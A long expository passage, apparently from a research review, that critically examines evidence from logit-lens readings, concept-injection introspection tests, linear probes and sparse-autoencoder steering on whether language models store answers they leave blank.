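Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked control questions. On factual ones with a clear answer, adding a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 percent means raising its logit relative to "no" by about 4.4, which multiplies the odds by about 80. If a factual question starts with a "yes" probability of 0.001 percent, the same increase in the odds brings it to only 0.08 percent, a change too small to show.

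Questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control. The same push would have raised a question that started at 50 percent to nearly 99 percent, but these questions moved by at most 8 points. Questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions more than the question about injection. So the effect isn't a uniform push towards "yes", but injection may also shift answers the model is unsure of.

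Random directions of the same size raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts, so the model was not reacting to just any disturbance.

The researchers also asked the model to pick the added concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. In the best condition, the answers read at layer 62 carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, about as much as narrowing nine equally likely options down to three. The model almost always recognized programming but never recognized cats or bread. Because the answer was a number, a leftover tendency to talk about programming would not have been enough to produce it.

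A model could still say "yes" without using any of this. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. When the model detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. They conclude that the model can detect something unusual without identifying it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used only the prompt to push four open models towards a concept, and the models often reported an injection even though there was none. A "yes" in the middle layers may therefore mean only that the earlier conversation left the model in an odd state.

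Lederman and Mahowald did see the late fall in much larger models when they applied the lens to trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B had answered "no" despite an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, and it dropped again near the output. On plain factual questions, injection lowered the ratio, so this was not a general push towards "yes" either. However, even a large increase in the ratio can leave "yes" unlikely. If "yes" is normally 10,000 times less likely than "no", a thousandfold increase still leaves it ten times less likely.

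Their other controls show how easily these models answer yes to nonsense. In one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29 percent of the time, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often about its own injected thoughts, and it made no false reports in 30 trials without an injection. But by the zero-success bound, 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 10 percent.

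### What lowers "yes" in the last layers?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations for the late drop but don't test them. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Pre-training may have had the same effect, since ordinary text rarely contains a machine reporting on its own activations. Or the question may be so strange that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

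The best evidence for the first explanation comes from another model. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, weakened the refusal behaviour that Gemma 3 27B had learned in post-training. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. Saying yes at random often enough to produce the same rise in detection would have raised false positives to about 59 percent. So the model seems to have had information that its refusal training kept out of the reply.

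But the same paper shows that post-training also produces the ability. The base version of Gemma, which had only pre-training, claimed to detect a concept in 42.3 percent of trials without one and in about 40 percent of trials with one, so it could not tell them apart. The researchers also tested copies of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, saved at successive stages of training. The ability first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training on example replies alone did not produce it, and neither did preference training with the labels shuffled.

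Post-training therefore seems both to create the ability to detect an injection and to suppress the report of it, so researchers studying blank replies cannot assume that the base model has the same knowledge as the chat model without the learned reluctance. In this case, the base model seems not to have detected the injection. The comparison covers only the base model's output, and its middle layers might still hold a signal. That is less likely, however, because the internal patterns that respond to injection in the chat model were much weaker in the base model.

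Those patterns include a group that Macar and colleagues call gates, which push the chat model towards "No" by default. They sit mostly in layers 45 to 61 of 62. When someone adds a concept, patterns in earlier layers turn the gates down, allowing a "yes". The researchers confirmed this by returning the gates to their normal level while a concept was present, which cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The gates still worked in the model with weakened refusals, so the default "No" and the refusal behaviour are at least partly separate. Either or neither could be responsible for the late fall in Qwen, because nobody has looked for the same patterns there.

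*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can hold an answer and not report it. The researchers added a concept at one of ten marked tokens and asked three small open models to name the token or answer "none". The models were right 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten.

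The researchers then traced the answer to two sets of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model named a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped to choose which. When the researchers returned the first set to its normal state, the models tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the location, so missing information did not explain the missing report in this case. But the researchers created that state on purpose, and the heads that affected whether the model named a position are in the middle layers, not the last few.

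A late fall can also occur without any learned reluctance. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked small open models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always one, two or three, and the models did little better than chance. Yet at most layers, a simple classifier could read the correct count from the activations at the end of the word with more than 80 percent accuracy. The lens showed the last layers favouring the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, they pushed the model towards answering "1" whatever the word. The same thing happened in both base and instruction-tuned models, and developers have no reason to train a model to hide letter counts.

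Datta and colleagues call this suppression, but their measure exaggerates it. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one, but only for questions the model got wrong. On those questions the wrong answer must be more probable by the last layer, so the gap is almost guaranteed to grow at some layer. The classifier's accuracy also dropped at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Part of the problem may be that the count doesn't fully reach that token, which would leave the last layers less to suppress.

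Post-training is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the fall in Qwen. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose comparing base and chat versions of the same model. But if the base version can't detect injections, there will be no "yes" signal to fall, and the comparison won't show what causes the fall. Weakening the refusal behaviour in a chat model and repeating the lens readings would be more informative. Learned refusal would be the cause if "yes" then stayed high through the last layers, and something else would have to be the cause if it still fell.

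### Uncertainty that the output doesn't show

The last step, from the final activations to the token probabilities, can also lose information. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, argue that this step erases the difference between recalling a fact and making one up. They taught Qwen2.5-3B five-digit codes for invented names, then asked it about names it had never seen. It often produced a code anyway, and in about 13 percent of these cases it gave the first digit a probability close to 1.

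The activations separated made-up codes from correct ones much better than the output probabilities did. For each name the model had learned, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations over several phrasings of the question. They measured how far a new question's activations were from the nearest average. A cut-off on this distance caught every made-up code without rejecting any correct ones, whereas catching them all with a cut-off on the spread of the output probabilities meant rejecting 99.5 percent of the correct codes.

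The distance had a built-in advantage in this experiment. The averages came from questions about the learned names, so a new question about one of those names would naturally land nearby. The measure may partly detect whether a question resembles the ones used to build it. The researchers also tried 196 ordinary factual questions with no extra training. The distance again separated the cases perfectly, while the output probabilities did only slightly better than chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distance was good but not perfect, and it got worse on tricky reasoning questions.

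This loss differs from the one in the injection experiments, because Liang and colleagues read the final layer, after the point where "yes" had already fallen in Qwen. Their result is about a model that answers confidently when it has nothing stored, whereas the worry with a blank is that the model has the answer stored but doesn't output it. Still, their result means that two blanks with identical output probabilities could come from quite different activations.

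### When a fall is not suppression

Wendler and colleagues found a case where a word's probability fell in the late layers although the model had lost no knowledge. They gave Llama 2 a list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank for its translation. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English word "flower". Then the probability of "flower" fell, and the correct Chinese word, 花, replaced it in the last five layers. A researcher tracking only "flower" would have seen a correct idea appear and then disappear, even though the model was producing the right answer.

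Something similar could happen with the Boardwalk question. If a model is about to reply "The band was Oasis", its middle layers might favour "Oasis" at the first position, and the later layers would have to lower it so that "The" can come first. To rule this out, a researcher can start the reply with "The band was" and take the readings after those words, where the name belongs.

The fall in probability can also be a correction. Early and middle layers often favour a common or obvious token that later layers replace. "Oasis" is an obvious guess for any question about a famous British band, so it could lead at layer 50 even in a model that has stored nothing about the Boardwalk. If later layers then move probability to "I don't know", they are removing a guess, which improves the reply. As with hints, asking about another club would help show whether the lead was only a guess.

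The lens alone can't settle the matter because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it shows correlations, not causes. Testing many questions with known answers would help more than studying one closely. Suppose a model leaves 100 such questions blank, and a name leads at layer 50 each time. If 80 of those names are correct, the later layers are mostly suppressing correct answers, and it makes sense to look for the cause. If only ten are correct, the later layers are mostly suppressing wrong guesses, and removing that suppression would give users 90 wrong names and ten right ones.

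## Can a trained probe find knowledge that the model never states?

The logit lens reads a middle layer through the model's own output matrix, so it misses anything this matrix hardly responds to. A probe doesn't have that limit, because researchers train it to read one chosen property from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. If a model leaves the Boardwalk question blank, a researcher can put "Oasis" after the question, run the model on the whole text, and see whether the probe rates the answer as correct. But a probe can also pick up patterns unrelated to what the model knows.

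### Building a probe

Researchers start with a set of questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They run the model on every question-answer pair and save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token. If h is that list of numbers, the probe multiplies each one by a weight, adds everything up with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

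Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until correct answers get high probabilities and incorrect ones get low ones. The language model doesn't change. The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted numbers, and w is a direction in the space of activations. The further an answer's activations lie along that direction, the higher the probability the probe gives it.

*LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing facts from training data to a model's output, describes a typical method. The researchers pair each question with one correct and one wrong answer, taking the wrong one from the model's own replies where possible. They train a separate probe for each layer, choose the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set (questions set aside for that choice), and test that layer's probe on further questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer scores higher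 than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers can also find a direction without fitting a classifier. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the correct one for each of 50 questions, then averaged the differences. A classifier trained on the same examples performed about equally well.

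The wrong answers matter because, when the researchers instead subtracted the activations for a question with no answer, the resulting direction mainly captured whether an answer was present. For Gemma 2 2B, that direction picked the right one of four options only 27.6 percent of the time, about as often as chance. The direction built from wrong answers was right 66.5 percent of the time, and the model's token probabilities 44.4 percent. The size of such gains calls for some caution, since the preprint is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

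Some probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. They can predict whether the model will answer correctly, but they can't show whether it has linked the Boardwalk to Oasis in particular. Detecting that link requires a probe that scores individual answers.

### Ranking the answers to one question

A probe could look good at scoring answers merely by detecting which questions are easy. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this by comparing only answers to the same question. Given a list of candidate answers and some way of scoring them, they define

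K = (correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs).

Suppose the candidate answers to the Boardwalk question are two correct ones, "Oasis" and "the band Oasis", and three wrong ones, "Blur", "Happy Mondays" and "The Smiths". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If "Oasis" ranks first and "the band Oasis" last, only "Oasis" ranks above the three wrong answers, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. If "Blur" ranks first, followed by both correct answers, each correct answer ranks above two wrong ones, so K is 4/6, or about 0.67.

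So K can go up even when the top answer changes from right to wrong, because it measures how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones across the whole list. Random ranking gives a K of 0.5 on average. (The paper gives 3/10 and 4/10 for the same two rankings, apparently counting all ten pairs among the five answers, but its own definition counts only the six that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.) A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0 otherwise.

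The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its activations. Under the paper's definition, the model has hidden knowledge if some score based on activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on the output.

### What *Inside-Out* found

Gekhman and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These facts are hard to guess, and each has a single clear answer. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 more times at temperature 1. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared these answers with the true one. The true answer was missing from the samples for 64 percent of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it.

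They compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output. The first was the probability of the whole answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for length. For the third, they showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and measured how much it favoured "A".

The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. Its advantage over the best output score averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent in Llama to 57 percent in Gemma. These are relative figures, so a 40 percent gap could mean a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for the larger Qwen3-32B was 12.5 percent.

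In each case, the best output score came from asking the model whether the answer was correct. The probe beat the plain probability of the answer by an even larger margin, particularly in Llama. So a model can often recognise an answer that it is unlikely to produce. When the model gives no answer, a researcher can test for this by asking "Is it Oasis?", without reading the activations.

One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and none of its 1,000 samples said "Volvo Buses". "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" got the same score on the question about correctness. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong answers. But it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, so it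 would have classified that answer as incorrect if judging it alone.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the model got no examples when judging whether an answer was correct. Some of the gap may come from this extra training rather than from information that the output lacks. A fairer test would use the same labelled answers to train a small classifier on the output scores. The paper also tested only three output scores, while the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible one.

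Choosing the top-ranked answer also helped less than one might expect from the gap in K. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Model | Greedy decoding | The probe's favourite sample | The probe's favourite, with the true answer added | At least one correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8 | 22.0 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
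| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 49.8 |

On average, the probe raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3 percent of questions, so the probe chose correctly for only about half of the questions it could have got right. Some of the correct samples were probably lucky guesses, which a probe for knowledge shouldn't be expected to find. Still, the gap in K mostly reflects a better ordering of the candidates, and much less often a complete answer already present in the activations.

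### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to these lists too, and for 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. They say the model knows these facts perfectly but practically never generates them. If so, this is an extreme form of the failed recall that Sok and colleagues also study, in which the model needs the right context to produce an answer.

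But a probe that ranked answers at random would also put the true one first in 10 percent of cases if each list had nine wrong candidates. We can therefore conclude little from the 9 percent figure until we know how long the lists were.

The 9 percent can only come from the 56 percent of questions with no correct sample. On those questions, the probe put the true answer first about 16 percent of the time (9/56). Random ranking would do about as well if each list held the true answer and about five wrong ones.

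The lists seem to have been much longer, at least for the questions about spouses. In its check of the grading, the paper reports 311,324 wrong answers to those questions across the three models. The roughly 1,400 combinations of model and question would have produced 1.4 million samples, so the count apparently leaves out repeats. On average, there were about 220 different wrong answers per question for each model, so a random ranking would put the true answer first less than once in 200 questions.

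Many of the lists could still be short despite the high average, though. If half the lists had five wrong candidates and half had 435, the average would still be 220, but random ranking would succeed 8 percent of the time. For random ranking to reach 16 percent, about a third of the lists would have to contain only one wrong candidate, or nearly two-thirds would have to contain only three. That seems unlikely when a model answers a hard question 1,000 times at temperature 1, though it is more plausible for questions about manufacturers than for questions about spouses.

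The result is weakest for Gemma. Adding the true answer raised the accuracy of the probe's choices by 3.9 points, and Gemma had no correct sample for about half of the questions. The probe therefore ranked the added answer first for at most 8 percent of those questions, which is what chance would give with 12 wrong candidates. Gemma had the largest gap in K of the three models, so a large gap doesn't imply a large number of hidden complete answers.

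*Inside-Out* plots the number of different answers per question but gives no chance rate for the 9 percent. It also applies a stricter test, which requires the model to give the true answer a probability below 1 percent, and 7.2 percent of questions pass. This makes it more certain that the model rarely generates the answer, but a random ranking would be just as likely to pass as before. The paper also shows that adding the true answer never improved results when answers were ranked by plain probability. That comparison can't replace a chance rate either, because the model had failed to produce these answers in 1,000 attempts, so plain probability was almost bound to rank them low.

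A more serious concern is that the added answer came from a database, while the others came from the model. In the probe's training set, the correct answers all matched the database's wording exactly, and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe might therefore have learned to prefer answers worded like database entries. To test this, researchers could add a decoy, such as another person's spouse, and count how often the probe ranks it first. If the probe ranked the decoy first 1 percent of the time and the true answer first 16 percent of the time, most of the 9 percent would be real hidden knowledge.

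The label "never generated" is also uncertain. Humans checked 540 answers that the judge model had rejected and found none that were correct. By the zero-success bound, though, up to 0.55 percent of rejected answers could still be correct, or about one per question, given 220 rejected answers for each. The true rate is probably much lower, but if the judge misses a single paraphrase, a rare answer can be mislabeled as never generated.

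The instructions to Llama and Mistral included the sentence "If you cannot answer for any reason, output None." Some of the 1,000 samples may therefore have been refusals to guess, so the absence of a correct name doesn't show that the model made 1,000 guesses.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 9 percent in Llama and Mistral, but the paper doesn't show how much of it is knowledge.

### Does the probe learn the facts itself?

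A probe's accuracy on its training examples is no evidence of what the model knows, because the probe can memorise them without finding anything general. It has thousands of weights, one for each number in the activations, and may have only a few thousand training examples. In *Inside-Out*, the probe classified 99.9 percent of its training examples correctly but only 64.0 percent of balanced test examples, where guessing would get 50 percent.

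A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers give each name or word an arbitrary label, such as by coin toss, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have no meaning, any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. A related check shuffles the correct and incorrect labels and repeats the whole procedure. Kazei did this and found that shuffled labels can still produce an apparent advantage of around one percentage point, partly because choosing the best-scoring of many layers usually overstates its performance slightly.

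A probe can also learn facts from its training set that carry over to the test. If the training set contains many musicians signed to Columbia, the probe may learn to favour "Columbia" as a record label, and it will then get some test questions right without using anything the model has computed. Gekhman and colleagues therefore kept the people, companies and other names in the training questions out of the test. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either word counts or the embeddings that enter the model's first layer. These did almost as well as the probe in training but got only 49 to 51 percent of the test examples right, so the probe's 64 percent must have come from what the layers had computed.

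### Truth, plausibility or difficulty?

The layers compute how well an answer fits the question as well as whether it is true. A probe could therefore separate "Oasis" from "Mozart" on the Boardwalk question by reading only how well each name fits. That would be harder with "Happy Mondays", which is wrong but plausible. If researchers invent the wrong answers themselves, many will be as easy to reject as "Mozart".

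*Inside-Out* reduces the problem by using wrong answers that the model generated. Comparing the probe with the model's output probabilities also helps, since a probe that only measured how probable the model rated each answer would do no better than those probabilities. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the true answer above one to which the model assigned a far higher probability. But a name can be plausible in ways that the output probabilities don't fully capture, so the comparison can't completely rule out the problem.

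In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish false answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those that don't. The first kind produce activations that largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detectors fail on them. The second kind form separate clusters and are easy to detect. The researchers conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the result is true. A model that connects the Boardwalk with Manchester and answers "Happy Mondays" might therefore produce much the same activations as if it had recalled "Oasis".

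Probes that read only the question have a related weakness, because some questions are hard for almost every model. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own activations or another model's activations on the same question. On standard tests, the model's own activations gave no advantage. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. A probe that predicts a blank or an error on the Boardwalk question may therefore be detecting that the club is obscure, which a probe on another model's activations could detect just as well.

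*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared activations with visible information in a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Early in a reply, a probe on the activations predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.530 for the probabilities of the tokens so far. Adding simple features of the question to those probabilities raised their AUROC to 0.681, nearly matching the probe. The activations still carried a signal when the study compared two answers to the same question. Question difficulty can't explain that signal, because it is the same for both answers.

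### Does the probe detect a refusal?

Many experiments give refusals the same label as wrong answers, since neither is correct. A probe that seems to predict errors may therefore be partly detecting that the model is about to decline. This would mislead someone studying why a model gives no answer, because the refusal is what they are trying to explain.

In November 2026, Kazei measured this effect in small models with two public sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The probe read the model's activations at the end of each question and predicted whether the reply would be correct. To find out how much the activations added, Kazei also trained classifiers on the question's text, length, subject and similar features. On PopQA, the probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

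The difference might have come from refusals, because Llama declined 62.9 percent of the PopQA questions and Qwen declined 1.7 percent. Kazei therefore removed the refusals, balanced the remaining correct and wrong answers, and retrained everything. Llama's margin fell from 24.9 to 20.8 points on PopQA and from 21.3 to 17.7 on TriviaQA. So refusals seem to account for about a sixth of the margin, and most of it comes from a difference between correct and wrong answers.

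The exact share is uncertain. Kazei repeated the original PopQA test on 30 random subsets and got margins between 20.6 and 29.0 points, a range that includes the figure without refusals. The first test also graded answers by string matching, while the second used a judge model, but the large difference between Llama and Qwen remained when Kazei checked for this.

Kazei also trained a probe to predict refusals directly. For Llama, it beat the text-based classifiers by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. The activations thus contain clear information about whether the model will refuse, and a probe would have used that information if it had helped predict the labels.

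Removing refusals makes the test cleaner but also removes the cases that matter most here. The remaining 20.8 points show that Llama's activations help predict which attempted answers will be right, but not that Llama has an answer to any question it declined.

A researcher could train a probe on questions that the model answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and then use it on questions that the model leaves blank. They trained their probe only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one. The training set therefore contained no refusals, and the model presumably knew the answer to every question in it.

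For the Boardwalk question, the researcher could add each of 20 Manchester bands in turn and see which one the probe ranks highest. A random ranking would put "Oasis" first 5 percent of the time, but a probe that responds to fame would put it first far more often. The test therefore also needs the control question about another club, followed by each of the same 20 bands.

As with the lens readings, testing many blank questions would be more convincing than testing one. If the true answer came first for 40 out of 100 questions, but for only about five when the same names followed other questions, the model would very probably have stored many of the missing facts.

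### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about an answer, but the model may not use that information when it replies. Suppose one number in the activations is high when the answer is correct, but all the later layers give it a weight of zero. A probe could read this number perfectly, yet changing it would not affect the output.

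The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. One part of the activations might represent that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, and another that Oasis came from there. A probe could add these together and give "Oasis" a high score even if the model had never connected the band with the club. A linear probe can only do simple computations of this kind, which is one reason researchers prefer it to a larger classifier.

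*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model. The second predicted the model's choice even more accurately, often more than 90 percent of the time. The same activations therefore contained information about both the right answer and the wrong one the model was going to give. Datta and colleagues could similarly read letter counts from models that miscounted.

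To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. Kazei did this with Qwen3-1.7B by pushing its activations along the direction that the correctness probe had found. Pushing either way had similar effects, mostly on a few questions where the model was already close to changing its answer. If the model had used that direction, one way should have produced more correct answers and the other fewer. This suggests that the direction does not control whether the model answers correctly, though the probe was already weak in that model.

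You also can't tell from a probe's accuracy how much influence its direction has. Kazei trained two probes to detect refusals, one on activations from just before the model's final normalisation and one on the same activations just after it. The probes were equally good at telling refusals from wrong answers, but shifting activations along one probe's direction had half the effect of shifting them along the other's. The same caution applies to the decoders that researchers use to look for traces of a fact after unlearning.

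Unused information is still relevant to a blank. If the activations reliably distinguish "Oasis" from other bands that fit equally well, the model has stored something about the Boardwalk, whether or not it uses that information. To explain the blank, a researcher would still have to find out why the information had no effect on the reply.

### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, the model may not have stored the facts, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Kazei's probes read only the end of the question. On Kazei's own question set, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B added at most about 3 points to what could be predicted from the text alone. Kazei says this result applies only to the model's state before the reply starts. By reading the exact tokens of the answer, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better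 than earlier methods did in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. A blank reply has no such tokens, so a researcher has to supply a candidate answer before trying this.

A probe's success also depends on which layer it reads. In *Inside-Out*, the probes improved over roughly the first third of the layers and then mostly levelled off, with a slight drop near the end. A probe on an early layer could therefore fail even if one on a later layer would succeed.

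Another possibility is that the training questions were too different from the test questions. Orgad and colleagues found that probes for truthfulness carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. In most of the models they tested, Armstrong and colleagues found that the direction for science questions was nearly unrelated to the direction for questions about common misconceptions. When the science direction was used to choose the best ending for an everyday story, three models scored 11 to 27 points lower than with their own token probabilities. However, Kazei's probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about four-fifths of its advantage over always guessing the more common label on a new set of questions, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost all of theirs.

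A probe can fail when the format of the answers changes. Armstrong and colleagues took their direction from short answers to science questions and used it to choose among five replies that a model had written to trivia questions. Accuracy was 35.3 percent, slightly below the 36.0 percent for greedy decoding, although at least one of the five replies was correct for 46.7 percent of questions. The researchers attribute the failure to the change from short answers to full sentences, which puts the last token in a very different context. They didn't test this explanation by training on full sentences, and the direction may instead have failed to separate true answers from the plausible errors that the model makes on its own.

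A linear probe also misses information that can only be read with a more complicated rule. Suppose two numbers in the activations have the same sign for correct answers and opposite signs for wrong ones, and each number is positive half the time in both groups. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups well, but their product is positive for every correct answer and negative for every wrong one. A more flexible probe could find this pattern, but it would also be better at memorising, so the control tasks would matter more.

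A failure is therefore more informative if the same probe works on similar questions. Suppose that, with the same format, layer and candidates, the probe ranks the true band first for most clubs that the model can answer questions about, but does no better than chance on the clubs that the model leaves blank. A broken probe or a bad choice of layer would then be unlikely, and missing knowledge more likely. The model could still have stored the facts in a form that the blank questions don't activate, and the probe would miss them because it can only read what the model computes from the prompt.

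## What inside a model makes it say that it does not know?

Researchers can probe a model for the correct answer missing from its reply. They can also look for whatever made the model decline, then strengthen or weaken it and see how the reply changes. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with "I don't have information about that", but reliably answers "Oasis" when researchers weaken one pattern in its activations. Then the fact was in the weights, and the pattern helped keep it out of the reply. But the best-studied patterns of this kind respond to whether a name is familiar, which isn't the same as whether the model has stored the fact.

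### Splitting activations into features

The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of directions, called features. It has many more features than the activations have numbers, but only a few are active at any token. After "the Boardwalk", for instance, the activations might be roughly 4 times a "nightclub" direction plus 2 times a "Manchester" direction, with thousands of other features at zero.

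Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders that work in two steps. If h stands for the activations, the first step computes how strongly each feature is active, and the second rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

a = JumpReLU(h · W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a · W_dec + b_dec.

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

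‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features),

so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder gets no labels. Researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest.

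They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. To find features for unknown names, they gave every feature a separation score:

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it).

A feature that is active for 80 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones scores 0.75, the difference between the two shares. The score for known names subtracts them in the opposite order. A feature could score well on films alone by responding to something peculiar to films, so the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the smaller model. The top "known" feature is active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the top "unknown" feature is active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

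As a check, the researchers tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had found similar features.

| Share of the songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The pattern is as expected, but it is too weak to reveal much about a single name. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 percent of the songs activated neither the "known" nor the "unknown" feature, although the model should have had no information about any of them. An inactive "unknown" feature is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises a name. The "known" feature may have activated for some new songs because they share titles with older ones.

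Unfamiliar names also tend to contain unlikely tokens, so the features might have been responding to those tokens instead. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation (at most 0.067) between a feature's activity and the probability of the token.

### Why steering is better evidence than correlation

A feature that is active whenever a model declines may still have nothing to do with the refusal. It might respond to odd spellings while some other part of the model does the work. Steering can test this because the researcher changes the feature and leaves the prompt alone. If d is the feature's direction and α the strength of the push,

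h_new = h + α · d.

Any change in the reply must then come from the push, but it could come from the push's size rather than its direction, since a large enough push will disrupt any model. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random features or directions at the same strength.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some questions and invented answers to others. Adding the "unknown" feature brought refusals close to 100 percent, well above the rate with ten random features. Adding this feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly, though it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

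Even if adding a feature causes refusals, ordinary refusals may not depend on that feature. To test whether they do, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama adding the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have linked refusals to a representation of familiarity that the base model already had. By contrast, the base version of Gemma 3 couldn't detect injected concepts.

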